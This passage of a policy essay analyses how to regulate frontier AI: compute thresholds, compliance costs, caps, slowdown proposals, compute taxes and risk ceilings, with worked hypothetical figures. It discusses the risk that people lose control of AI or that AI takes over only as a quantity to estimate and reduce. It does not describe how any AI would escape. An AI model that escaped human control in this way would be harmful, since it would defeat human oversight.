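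Compliance costs are also uncertain. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for the final votes, estimates the law's cost to the state but not to developers. The emergency services office may spend a few million dollars a year receiving and reviewing reports, and the technology department may spend several hundred thousand on its yearly review of definitions. In a letter quoted in the analysis, Anthropic, a large AI developer that supported the bill, said that it and many of its competitors already did most of what the bill required. If so, the law adds little to these companies' costs. It also adds less to safety than its list of requirements suggests, except where a company would otherwise have stopped doing what the law requires.

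### A hundred models

In a hypothetical example, ten models are above 10²⁶ FLOP and another ninety are between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Covering each of the ten avoids $50 million of expected harm, and covering each of the ninety avoids $1 million. Compliance costs $2 million per model.

| Models covered | Harm avoided | Compliance cost | Harm avoided per model | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten | $500m | $20m | $50m | $480m |
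| All hundred | $590m | $200m | $5.9m | $390m |
| Step from ten to a hundred | $90m | $180m | $1m | −$90m |

The higher threshold, which covers only the ten largest models, is better because covering the other ninety would cost $180 million and avoid only $90 million of harm. A regulator who looked only at the average would cover all hundred, because the average harm avoided per model is $5.9 million, nearly three times the compliance cost. But the ten largest models account for most of the harm avoided, just as the first stool test found most of the cancers.

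The result depends on very small probabilities. If the harm is a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, avoiding $50 million of expected harm means lowering its probability by 1 in 20,000. Covering the smaller models would lower it by 1 in 1,000,000 and would need to lower it by 1 in 500,000 to break even, a difference too small for any safety test to detect.

A small chance that a lower-compute model is very dangerous could therefore reverse the answer. Suppose each of the ninety has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being so dangerous that covering it would avoid another $2 billion of harm. This raises the expected benefit of covering each one from $1 million to $3 million. Covering all hundred models now has an expected net benefit of $570 million, compared with $480 million for covering only the top ten. If the chances are independent, there is still a 91 percent probability that none of the ninety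 turns out to be that dangerous, in which case the $180 million spent on covering them would look wasted.

The $2 billion is the harm the law prevents, which may be much less than the harm the model could do. If a dangerous model would do $10 billion of damage and the law's testing and reporting prevent it one time in five, the avoided harm is $2 billion. If they prevent it only one time in twenty, the benefit falls to $1.5 million per model and the ninety models again aren't worth covering. California's legislators seem to have considered a similar trade-off. They wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may then need further legislation.

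### Finding the dangerous models among the ninety

The $1 million benefit per smaller model is itself an average. Suppose the twenty largest of the ninety bring benefits of $3.5 million each and the other seventy bring $20 million in total. A threshold that covers the thirty largest models overall then has a net benefit of $510 million, more than either of the original options. The thresholds at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ are round numbers, and there is no reason to expect the best threshold to be one of them.

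A cheap test could improve on this. If one model accounts for all $90 million in benefits and a $100,000 test can identify it, the regulator could test all ninety models and require full compliance only from those that fail. Testing would cost $9 million. Even if eight harmless models also failed, full compliance for the nine would cost $18 million, so covering the smaller models would produce a net gain of $63 million instead of a net loss of $90 million.

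Regulators could also impose lighter duties, such as a short report. If the report cost $100,000 and secured 30 percent of the benefit, the gain would be $200,000 per model, or $18 million for all ninety. The state laws also have light and heavy duties, but they assign the heavy ones by developer revenue.

To catch dangerous small models, the 2023 executive order set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. This makes sense if those models can do serious harm with far less compute than a chatbot. Heim thought one model had already passed the lower threshold by April 2024, when none had passed the general one.

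### Compute as a proxy for harm

All these calculations assume that models with more training compute are more dangerous on average. Heim defends this as a rough rule. Researchers have found *scaling laws*, regular relationships between a model's training compute and its performance, and he expects more capable models to do more harm if people misuse them or if they behave in unexpected ways. He also gives practical reasons for using compute:

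- A developer can estimate it before training starts, early enough to take precautions such as protecting the model from theft.
- It is one number, and fairly cheap to calculate.
- Cloud companies can check it without seeing the developer's secrets.
- Training costs rise with compute, so the duties fall on developers who can afford them.

Heim wants governments to use compute only to decide which models to look at more closely. Test results should then determine what happens to those models. The late 2024 Transformer article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes the same case and adds that the alternatives would be harder on small companies. Without a threshold, a government that wanted to catch dangerous models would have to require expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that are very unlikely to be dangerous. Other possible triggers, such as the number of users,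 are known only after release.

Computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in a widely cited 2024 critique of compute thresholds that compute can be a poor proxy for risk. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept this point in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They think the problem matters a lot for rules that restrict what a model may do, which need careful cost-benefit analysis, but much less for rules that only produce information, such as required registration of large models, because covering too many would at worst create some unnecessary paperwork.

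Whether they are right in the example depends on the compliance cost. If registration costs $20,000 per model, covering the ninety unnecessarily would waste at most $1.8 million, which is small next to a net benefit of $480 million. At $2 million per model, the waste could reach $180 million. Like registration, yearly audits such as those in Illinois only produce information, but they probably cost much more than filling in a form.

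### Better algorithms and a fixed threshold

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. In the 2024 Hyperdimensional newsletter article *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, Dean Ball cites a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year after its release, with roughly one-eighteenth as many parameters. Ball thinks this leaves governments with two bad options. If they raise the threshold as the largest models grow, smaller developers will soon reach the same capabilities without being covered. If they leave it unchanged, it will eventually cover much of the industry.

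Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. After three years, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model with 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is near the bottom of the ninety smaller models' range. Whether the threshold should then move up or down depends on why the models are dangerous.

Some dangers depend only on what a model can do. If a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, it may be just as dangerous three years later. Most of the ninety models would then be worth covering, and the threshold should come down. Other dangers depend on the model being ahead of what defenders have. A model that finds flaws in software does the most harm before defenders have used an equally good model to repair those flaws. Three years later, covering it may avoid less than $2 million of harm, and the threshold should go up. A single threshold can't be both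 lowered and raised, which is an argument for separate thresholds like the one for biological data.

Heim points out that cheaper chips lower the price of a training run without changing what a given amount of compute can achieve, so they aren't in themselves a reason to move the threshold. But they bring more models above it. If each of these models is as dangerous as the ones already covered, the government should cover them too, and total costs and benefits will both rise.

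The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new act of the European Parliament. California's technology department must recommend changes every year from January 2027, but only the Legislature can make them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust who was covered.

### Models that think for longer

A model also uses compute when it answers questions (*inference*). In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which did better on many tasks when given more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this made training compute a worse guide to danger. OpenAI's much smaller o1-mini beat many of the leading models at mathematics and programming, although it was almost certainly trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

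OpenAI trained these models with a lot of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that succeed. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that developers once used about 1 percent of their training compute for the stages after the main training run, and that outside estimates put the share at 10 to 20 percent by 2025. California's law counts this compute towards the threshold. Inference is harder to account for because it can make a model more capable without adding to its training compute.

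In the example, heavier use of inference could raise the benefit of covering each of the ninety models from $1 million to $3 million while their training compute stays the same. Transformer suggests that governments could also count inference compute. That would lose some of the advantages Heim lists, because nobody knows before release how long users will run a model on each question. A model's total inference compute also rises with its popularity, so a weak model that answers billions of easy questions could pass the threshold before a dangerous one that a few experts run for days. A limit on compute per question would reflect the danger better, but developers would need to know how their customers use the model.

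### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid these problems by regulating companies instead of models. The law would cover any company whose yearly spending on AI research or on compute passed a certain amount. It would apply to everything the company does at the frontier, including small models like o1-mini and risks not tied to a particular model, such as an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems. They compare this to how American law regulates banks and insurers.

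The main objection is that a small company can build a dangerous model. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology industry groups raised it against the $500 million revenue test in SB 53. They quoted the state's expert working group, which had cautioned against company-level tests and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with a hugely influential model. The working group also worried that such tests could cover very large companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

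The three states avoid the second mistake, because their heavier duties apply only to companies that pass both the compute test and the revenue test. But requiring both makes the first mistake more likely. Suppose two of the top ten models belong to developers with less than $500 million in revenue, are as dangerous as the other eight, and the lighter duties achieve nothing. The net benefit then falls from $480 million to $384 million. A spending test would do better here, because a start-up that has raised billions from investors may have little revenue, but it can't train a very large model without spending a lot on compute.

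*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends separate thresholds for cost and compute, with the law applying to any model that meets either one. This would cover more dangerous models than requiring a model to meet both, but also more harmless ones.

### Staying just below the line

A compute threshold gives developers a reason to stay under it. Heim argues that using less compute to do so will generally make a model less capable and so less dangerous. This is a good argument when the reduction in compute is large, but a developer just above the threshold needs only a small reduction, which may not make the model much less dangerous.

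A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $100 million if a leading chip rents for $1.80 an hour, the price Heim used in 2024, and performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Compliance at $2 million would add 2 percent to that. Suppose a developer loses $0.5 million in profit if it trains with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP less than it would like, and $2 million if it trains with 10²⁵ FLOP less. Small reductions lose little profit because the last bit of training is barely worth its price. A developer that would ideally use 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP will then stay just below the threshold, which saves it $1.5 million after the lost profit. Developers that want to use more than 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP will comply. If compliance cost $8 million, developers that wanted to use up to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would stay below the threshold, a range twice as wide.

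A model that is 5 percent smaller is almost as dangerous, but the developer no longer has to test it. If covering it would have avoided $50 million of harm, society loses about $48 million while the company saves $1.5 million. The loss is this large because the threshold is set above models that are well worth covering. If the threshold were set where covering a model is worth about $2 million, avoidance would do little harm, because models just above the line would barely be worth covering.

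Ball claims more broadly that thresholds strengthen the whole industry's incentive to use less compute. He contrasts them with American banking rules based on size, which work against companies' general wish to grow. But a fixed compliance cost gives developers a reason to cut compute only when they are near the threshold. A developer planning a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to cut it by 90 percent to get under the threshold and save $2 million. His comparison suggests that a revenue test is harder to game than a compute test, since few companies would turn away customers to avoid writing a safety plan. The states also count the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer can't get under the revenue threshold by splitting itself up.

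Developers can also report a figure below the threshold by leaving out some of what they spent. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model had cost less than $6 million to develop, but that figure didn't include the cost of R1, a stronger model that had helped to train V3. Casper, Bailey and Schreier would therefore count everything a developer spends on a project, including failed attempts and models used as teachers. They would exclude work that only makes a model safer, so that the threshold doesn't discourage it. They would also require an itemised report that auditors can check.

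The laws differ in what compute they count. The EU count includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*. California's definition mentions fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other changes to an existing model, but not synthetic data. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such differences could leave a model regulated in one state but not in another, even if both states use a threshold of 10²⁶.

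### Federal cost-benefit review

State legislatures and the EU don't need White House approval for their thresholds. A US federal agency would have to send a similar rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget that reviews regulations and their cost-benefit analyses. As of 2024, this review seemed unlikely to stop a rule on advanced AI. Agencies withdrew about 6 percent of rules during review, often for political reasons. Many cost-benefit analyses were only a few pages long, and officials often wrote them after deciding what the rule would say. Such an analysis gives OIRA little evidence that a rule is too strict. A detailed one can lead OIRA to ask for changes, especially if the rule is narrow and technical.

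The courts also seemed unlikely to block a rule because of its cost-benefit analysis. Opponents challenge most large federal rules, and about 30 percent of the challenged rules lose, but judges rarely examine the calculations closely. An agency mostly has to give a reason for each choice, and it can argue that a benefit is too hard to quantify. Cass Sunstein, who once ran OIRA, has speculated that a $600 million rule to prevent financial crises could survive in court without any estimate of its benefits. An agency trying to prevent an AI catastrophe could make a similar argument.

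This evidence is from 2024, and some of it comes from conversations with a few lawyers. Since then the Supreme Court has abandoned *Chevron*, which may make judges less willing to defer to agencies in general, and a new administration has taken over OIRA. By one count, the first Trump administration lost in court on about 90 percent of its challenged rules.

A disadvantage of a lenient review is that OIRA might approve the rule without insisting on the incremental comparison that Circular A-4 recommends, even if the agency reported only average benefits of $5.9 million and average costs of $2 million per model.

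## Caps on AI compute and the cost of each unit of risk removed

The laws in the previous section let developers train a model of any size if they meet duties such as testing and reporting. Other proposals would ban training runs above a certain size or slow the companies with the most advanced models. These limits can cost far more than a safety report, because people get some models late or never.

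### Proposed caps on training runs

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them give numerical compute caps, which range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), has the lowest cap. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3, and have inspectors monitor runs above 10²². Developers could use at most 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model. The drafters judged from existing models how much compute seems safe with mid-2025 algorithms. They would rather limit models' capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training.

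Two other proposals, by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, set the cap at 10²⁷ FLOP and require licences or monitoring from 10²⁵. They also limit computing speed, to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second in Miotti's proposal and 10²⁰ in Aguirre's. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about four months at Aguirre's speed limit and more than three years at Miotti's, so Miotti's speed limit may hold developers back more than the cap does.

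The fourth proposal, the "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), would combine limits inside chips, tracking of chip sales and export controls. *How to Catch a GPU* lists it as a ban above 10²⁵ FLOP, although Al Ramiah and colleagues also give that figure as an example of a ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny.

A cap needs a lot of enforcement. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a regime in which governments would monitor AI chips, track where new ones go and restrict research that makes the cap less effective, such as work on training a model across scattered data centres. If somebody had already built a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would also have to monitor inference. The control cost of a cap therefore includes inspections and lost research as well as the models that developers don't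 train.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes tradable permits for compute, mainly to make AI more efficient and accessible. Permits can limit total compute, but one company could buy enough for an enormous training run. A government worried about catastrophe would probably need a separate limit on the size of each run.

### Proposals to slow the frontier

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written the following week by a group that forecasts AI progress, sets out four options for American companies:

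- A temporary pause, in which companies could use their compute only to serve customers.
- Minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. That would leave 5 percent for making models more capable.
- A delay on using new models for AI research, for example until nine months after they finish training.
- A ceiling on risk, for example a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

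Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, so the second option would require companies to publish most of their safety work. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors.

The AI Futures Project thinks a risk ceiling would be best if assessors could judge risk well. Fixed compute shares add most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak, but extra time is more useful later, when models are more dangerous and can also help with safety research.

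IFP, a think tank, would set thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks, but would not impose a slowdown yet. If companies crossed these thresholds, the government would encourage a shift of compute and talent towards safety or new uses of existing AI.

### Why damage per FLOP is a poor unit

A regulator choosing among these limits might want a figure for damage per FLOP, similar to damage per ton of carbon dioxide. Suppose a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP causes $1 billion of expected damage, an average of $10 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. Applying that average would also assign $1 billion of expected damage to a thousand small projects that together use 10²⁶ FLOP, even if they are harmless.

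Better algorithms would also quickly make the figure out of date. By a 2024 estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls to about a third each year, so the damage per 10¹⁸ FLOP from an equally dangerous model would rise to $30 after one year and $270 after three.

The expected damage per FLOP also depends on what the compute is used for. Companies use the same chips to train stronger models, answer customers' questions and do safety research. Compute used for successful safety research reduces the expected damage, so its damage per FLOP is negative.

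The cost per percentage point of risk removed is a more useful unit because a regulator can use it to compare a cap, a pause and more safety research, provided somebody can estimate how much risk each one removes.

### How far a cap slows better algorithms

If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP will fit under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about four years. But researchers need compute to find better algorithms, so a strict cap might slow that decline.

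Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this with 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in the main training stage of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He used each innovation's original publication to estimate the total compute used in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many innovations would have fit under various limits.

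Many of the 36 innovations needed little compute. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all large language models use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. The draft treaty's cap on a training run is 25,000 times higher. About half of the innovations would have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips.

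Limits on total compute also stop different research than limits on hardware do. Nine of the innovations took almost no FLOP because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and didn't require training a model. Testing some of them still took a lot of hardware. One method for spreading training across many chips used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the compute used for innovations, excluding those that needed almost none, has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP, and a cap near that level could then have a larger effect.

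The estimates miss failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the innovations may have taken much more compute than the publications report. But researchers with little compute would probably learn to use it more carefully. Barnett also didn't measure how much each innovation improved the models, so losing half of the innovations could slow progress by much more or much less than half.

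The study suggests that most of the delay from a cap on training runs would come from the cap itself, and little from slower research. A government that wants a longer delay would have to lower the cap repeatedly or restrict research directly, as *The Closing Window* describes, and both add to the cost.

### Hazard removed per unit of lost services

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assesses limits on AI by calculating how much danger a company removes, at the margin, for each unit of service its customers give up. He does this without assigning a damage figure to compute.

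In his model, one company without regulation uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research (which produces stronger models), 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI.

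The danger has two sources. Some of it builds up each month that a model of a given capability is in use, and some comes from each step up in capability. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both for the rest of the period. The *hazard* is the chance of catastrophe per month if none has happened yet. If the hazard adds up to H over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

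so a 75 percent probability corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

A regulator wants to reduce this probability within two limits. The *service budget* limits what customers lose. In Gan's main case, they may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value they would otherwise receive during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Under the deadline, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a foreign rival take the lead.

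The value of services rises with the square root of the compute that customers get, so cutting their share from 45 to 35.2 percent lowers that value by 11.5 percent and uses up the budget. If the company moves the freed compute to safety research for the whole period, the safety share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent.

Spending the same budget early works better. In the best plan of this kind that Gan found, the company starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and returns to 5 percent by the middle of the capability range. This reduces the risk from 75 percent at full speed to 51 percent. Knowledge gained early reduces nearly all of the later danger, and customers lose less early on because there is less compute and the models are weaker. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the same approach reduces it to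 14 percent.

### Who should give up the compute

The extra compute for safety can also come from capability research. Suppose the company has already raised the safety share to 14.8 percent by reducing services to customers and wants to add one more percentage point. The table shows the hazard this would remove per unit of service lost. One unit of service is about 3.2 percent of what customers would receive during the 18 months at full speed.

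| Where the point comes from | Hazard removed | Services lost | Hazard removed per unit of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use its compute afterwards | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they can't | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking the point from capability research removes about 25 percent more hazard, because slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. It also delays the end of the period by 0.11 months.

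The cost of that delay depends on how much of the research compute customers can use once the company no longer needs it. If they can use it all, their share jumps to 95 percent when the period ends, so even a short delay is expensive and it is cheaper to take compute from customers. If they can't use more than 45 percent, a delay costs them much less, and it is cheaper to take compute from capability research.

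A larger service budget also favours taking compute from capability research. At a budget of about 30 percent, customers have only 22 percent of the compute. Taking another point from them would then do more harm than taking it from capability research, even if customers could use all of capability research's compute afterwards.

### What the larger budgets buy

Gan's results for larger budgets also show how the average and incremental figures diverge. The probabilities below come from the best plans he found when customers can use all the research compute afterwards. The last two columns, which are new calculations, give the percentage points of catastrophe probability removed for each 1 percent of services given up.

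| Service budget | Probability of catastrophe | Average reduction | Incremental reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| 34.5% | 33.9% | 1.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 69.1% | 21.1% | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |

A government willing to give up 1 percent of services for each half point of risk removed should stop at the middle budget. If it looked only at the average, it would choose the largest budget.

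A government can rank the sources of compute without settling how dangerous AI is, because customers and capability research would stay in the same order even if every hazard in the model were ten times smaller. The right size for the budget does depend on the danger. An 11.5 percent budget removes 24 points of risk if the full-speed risk is 75 percent, but only 2.4 points if it is 5 percent. Gan's measure can therefore help a government reduce risk with the smallest loss of services, but someone still has to decide how many services to give up for each point of risk removed.

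Gan calls his results a conditional scenario, not an estimate. The 75 percent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce it to 40 percent, which determines how productive safety research is in his model. The main results assume that the danger ends when AI reaches the top level. In one test where the danger continues, a plan with the 11.5 percent budget leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

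The choice between customers and capability research also depends on their starting shares. If capability research starts with more than 64 percent of the compute instead of 50, it is the cheaper source at the 11.5 percent budget, whatever customers can use later. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 didn't go to serving paying customers. But that figure includes free users and some safety work, so it doesn't show that capability research had more than 64 percent.

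### What a percentage point of risk is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a March 2025 draft, the Stanford economist Charles Jones puts a dollar value on the risk. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones's main case counts only people alive today, so the figure doesn't depend on any view about future generations.

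The $100,000 is the total value of removing the risk. It doesn't show how much to spend, because spending has diminishing returns. In Jones's main example, the risk of extinction after ten years is 1 percent, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP removes 0.25 percentage points, half of what can be removed. A second year's GDP removes another 0.125 points, and a third removes 0.0625.

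The best level of spending follows from the marginal rule:

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

The left side is the benefit people would get from consuming one more dollar. The right side is the reduction in the risk δ from spending that dollar on safety, multiplied by the discounted value of people's future lives. Jones calculates that the best level of safety spending in his example is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. When he varies the assumptions at random, the best level averages 8.1 percent of GDP and is zero in a third of the cases.

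These figures seem much too high for a 1 percent risk. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and removes a third of a percentage point of risk. Jones values removing a whole point at about 1.2 years of GDP, after allowing for discounting and for people being ten years older, so removing a third of a point is worth about 0.4 years. The draft appears to compare the benefits of ten years of spending with the cost of one year.

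If the cost of all ten years counts, the best level of spending in Jones's main example is zero. The same formula gives 8.3 percent of GDP a year if the initial risk is 5 percent, and 15.8 percent if it is 10 percent. These higher risks are close to the median answers in surveys of AI researchers. Heavy spending can therefore still be justified, but only if the risk is higher or the spending more effective than Jones assumes in his main example. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considers.

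Nobody has tested whether a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The result depends on how much protection the money buys, as with Gan's safety research.

### Adopting AI gradually

Jones assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safe. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman study how fast society should adopt a technology whose risks it is still learning about. They find that adoption should be gradual, and that delaying it can be worthwhile if the harm is irreversible.

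Suppose adopting AI in some industry brings $200 billion of benefits but has a 30 percent chance of doing $500 billion of irreversible damage. Adopting it now has an expected net benefit of $50 billion. If waiting a year costs $10 billion in lost benefits but reveals whether the technology is dangerous, society can adopt it if it is safe and reject it otherwise. The expected net benefit is then 70 percent of $190 billion, or $133 billion.

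This argument for waiting depends on people learning about the danger without adopting the technology. If they learn mostly by using it, they may learn little from waiting a year. Joshua Gans (2025) finds that learning through use generally favours faster adoption. A trial in a few low-risk industries could provide some of the information at a lower risk, unless the danger appears only when AI is used everywhere.

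### Taxing compute

Jones ends his draft by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue for safety research. A wider dispute about taxing compute followed in 2026. The economist Simon Johnson supported a tax, while the economist Brian Albrecht and ITIF, a technology think tank, opposed it. Such a tax could have several purposes, and an argument for one may not support the others.

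A government doesn't need to estimate catastrophic risk to set a compute tax meant to raise revenue or address concerns about jobs. To raise revenue, it should tax as much compute as possible at a rate that doesn't drive much of it away. If it is worried about jobs, it might want to offset the payroll taxes that companies pay for workers but not for AI systems, or to help people who lose their jobs. The right rate then depends on wages and employment.

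A tax meant to address catastrophic risk should equal the expected damage. If a training run raises the probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, the tax should be $100 million, which could easily double the run's cost. A harmless run should not be taxed. A flat tax on all compute would tax safety research and customers' everyday questions at the same rate as the most dangerous training run.

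A modest tax would also do little to slow progress. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they make up for a 10 percent tax in about a month. A company that is sure its model is safe may also just pay the tax, whereas a cap applies to every developer, confident or worried. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) show that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risk.

### What is known about AI's risk curve

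Estimates of the total risk vary widely. In the AI Futures Project's example, the chance of an AI takeover is 75 percent if development goes at full speed. In 2022, the group Samotsvety Forecasting put the chance of a takeover by 2100 at 25 percent. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. Jones uses 1 percent. The estimates differ partly because they use different definitions and time spans. A 75 percent risk from unrestrained development could also be consistent with a much lower overall estimate if governments are likely to restrain development.

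None of these estimates shows how the risk changes with compute, which a cap depends on. In the earlier example, four risk curves with the same total risk led to caps from 2 to 8 units. An expert who puts the total risk at 10 percent may think that every large training run adds a little risk, or that nearly all the risk begins at some unknown level of capability.

No AI catastrophe of this kind has happened, so there are no data linking training compute to catastrophe. Researchers can measure how compute improves performance on tests, but they would still have to estimate how better performance changes the chance of catastrophe.

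Theory can show what a sudden jump in risk would imply, but not whether there is one. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models an AI system with some quantity, perhaps its compute, that varies randomly around a critical level. The loss is zero below that level, but above it the system can move to a very different state and do enormous damage. The chance of a very large loss is then almost the same as the chance of crossing the critical level, so a regulator can limit the chance of such a loss by limiting the chance of a crossing.

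Perrier's illustrative formula contradicts an assumption of his theorem, however. The theorem assumes that the loss is greatest just past the critical level, but in the formula the loss starts at zero there and grows as the system goes further past it. A small overshoot is disastrous under the theorem's assumption and nearly harmless under the formula, so the two imply different caps. Perrier has no data that could show which is closer to the truth, and he doesn't say what the critical quantity would be.

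### Capping the risk itself

If compute is a poor measure of danger, a government could limit the danger directly, as in the AI Futures Project's ceiling of 1 percent per company per month. Each company could then choose its cheapest way to comply, such as slowing down, monitoring its models more closely, or using a safer but less efficient design.

A risk of one percent a month is still high. The AI Futures Project points out that US aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. One percent a month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, and the outcome would be much worse.

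A monthly ceiling on risk also doesn't limit the total risk over time. If three companies each run a 1 percent risk every month, the chance of catastrophe is about 42 percent over 18 months and 59 percent over 30 months. A company that slows down to stay under the ceiling may spend more months close to it. A government could instead cap each company's total risk for the whole period.

Strict ceilings may also conflict with deadlines. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) presents a related model in which, without new safety research, the final AI system would be about 57 times too dangerous to meet the ceiling. Learning enough to meet it would take about 17 months even if all compute went to safety research, and the whole period may last at most 30 months. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could meet both the ceiling and the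 deadline.

His solution is to do safety research first and then develop AI at the original speed. Since compute quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its compute for capability research instead of half. In one version, customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services, and the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to meet both limits. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a regulator can't know in advance whether the plan would work.

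The risk ceiling itself is even harder to check, because auditors have to know the monthly chance of an event that has never happened. To enforce minimum compute shares, they have to see how a company uses its chips, and to enforce a delay on new models, they have to see which models its researchers use. The AI Futures Project would average the judgements of several outside assessors, but it expects companies to press them for low estimates and warns that a hostile government could use the system to punish a company it dislikes.

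Regulators would learn very slowly from experience that a risk estimate was wrong. If three companies each run a 1 percent monthly risk of catastrophe, the chance of a year without one is 70 percent. If the risk is ten times lower, the chance is 96 percent. A year without a catastrophe is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely under the lower risk, so it is weak evidence that the companies are safe.
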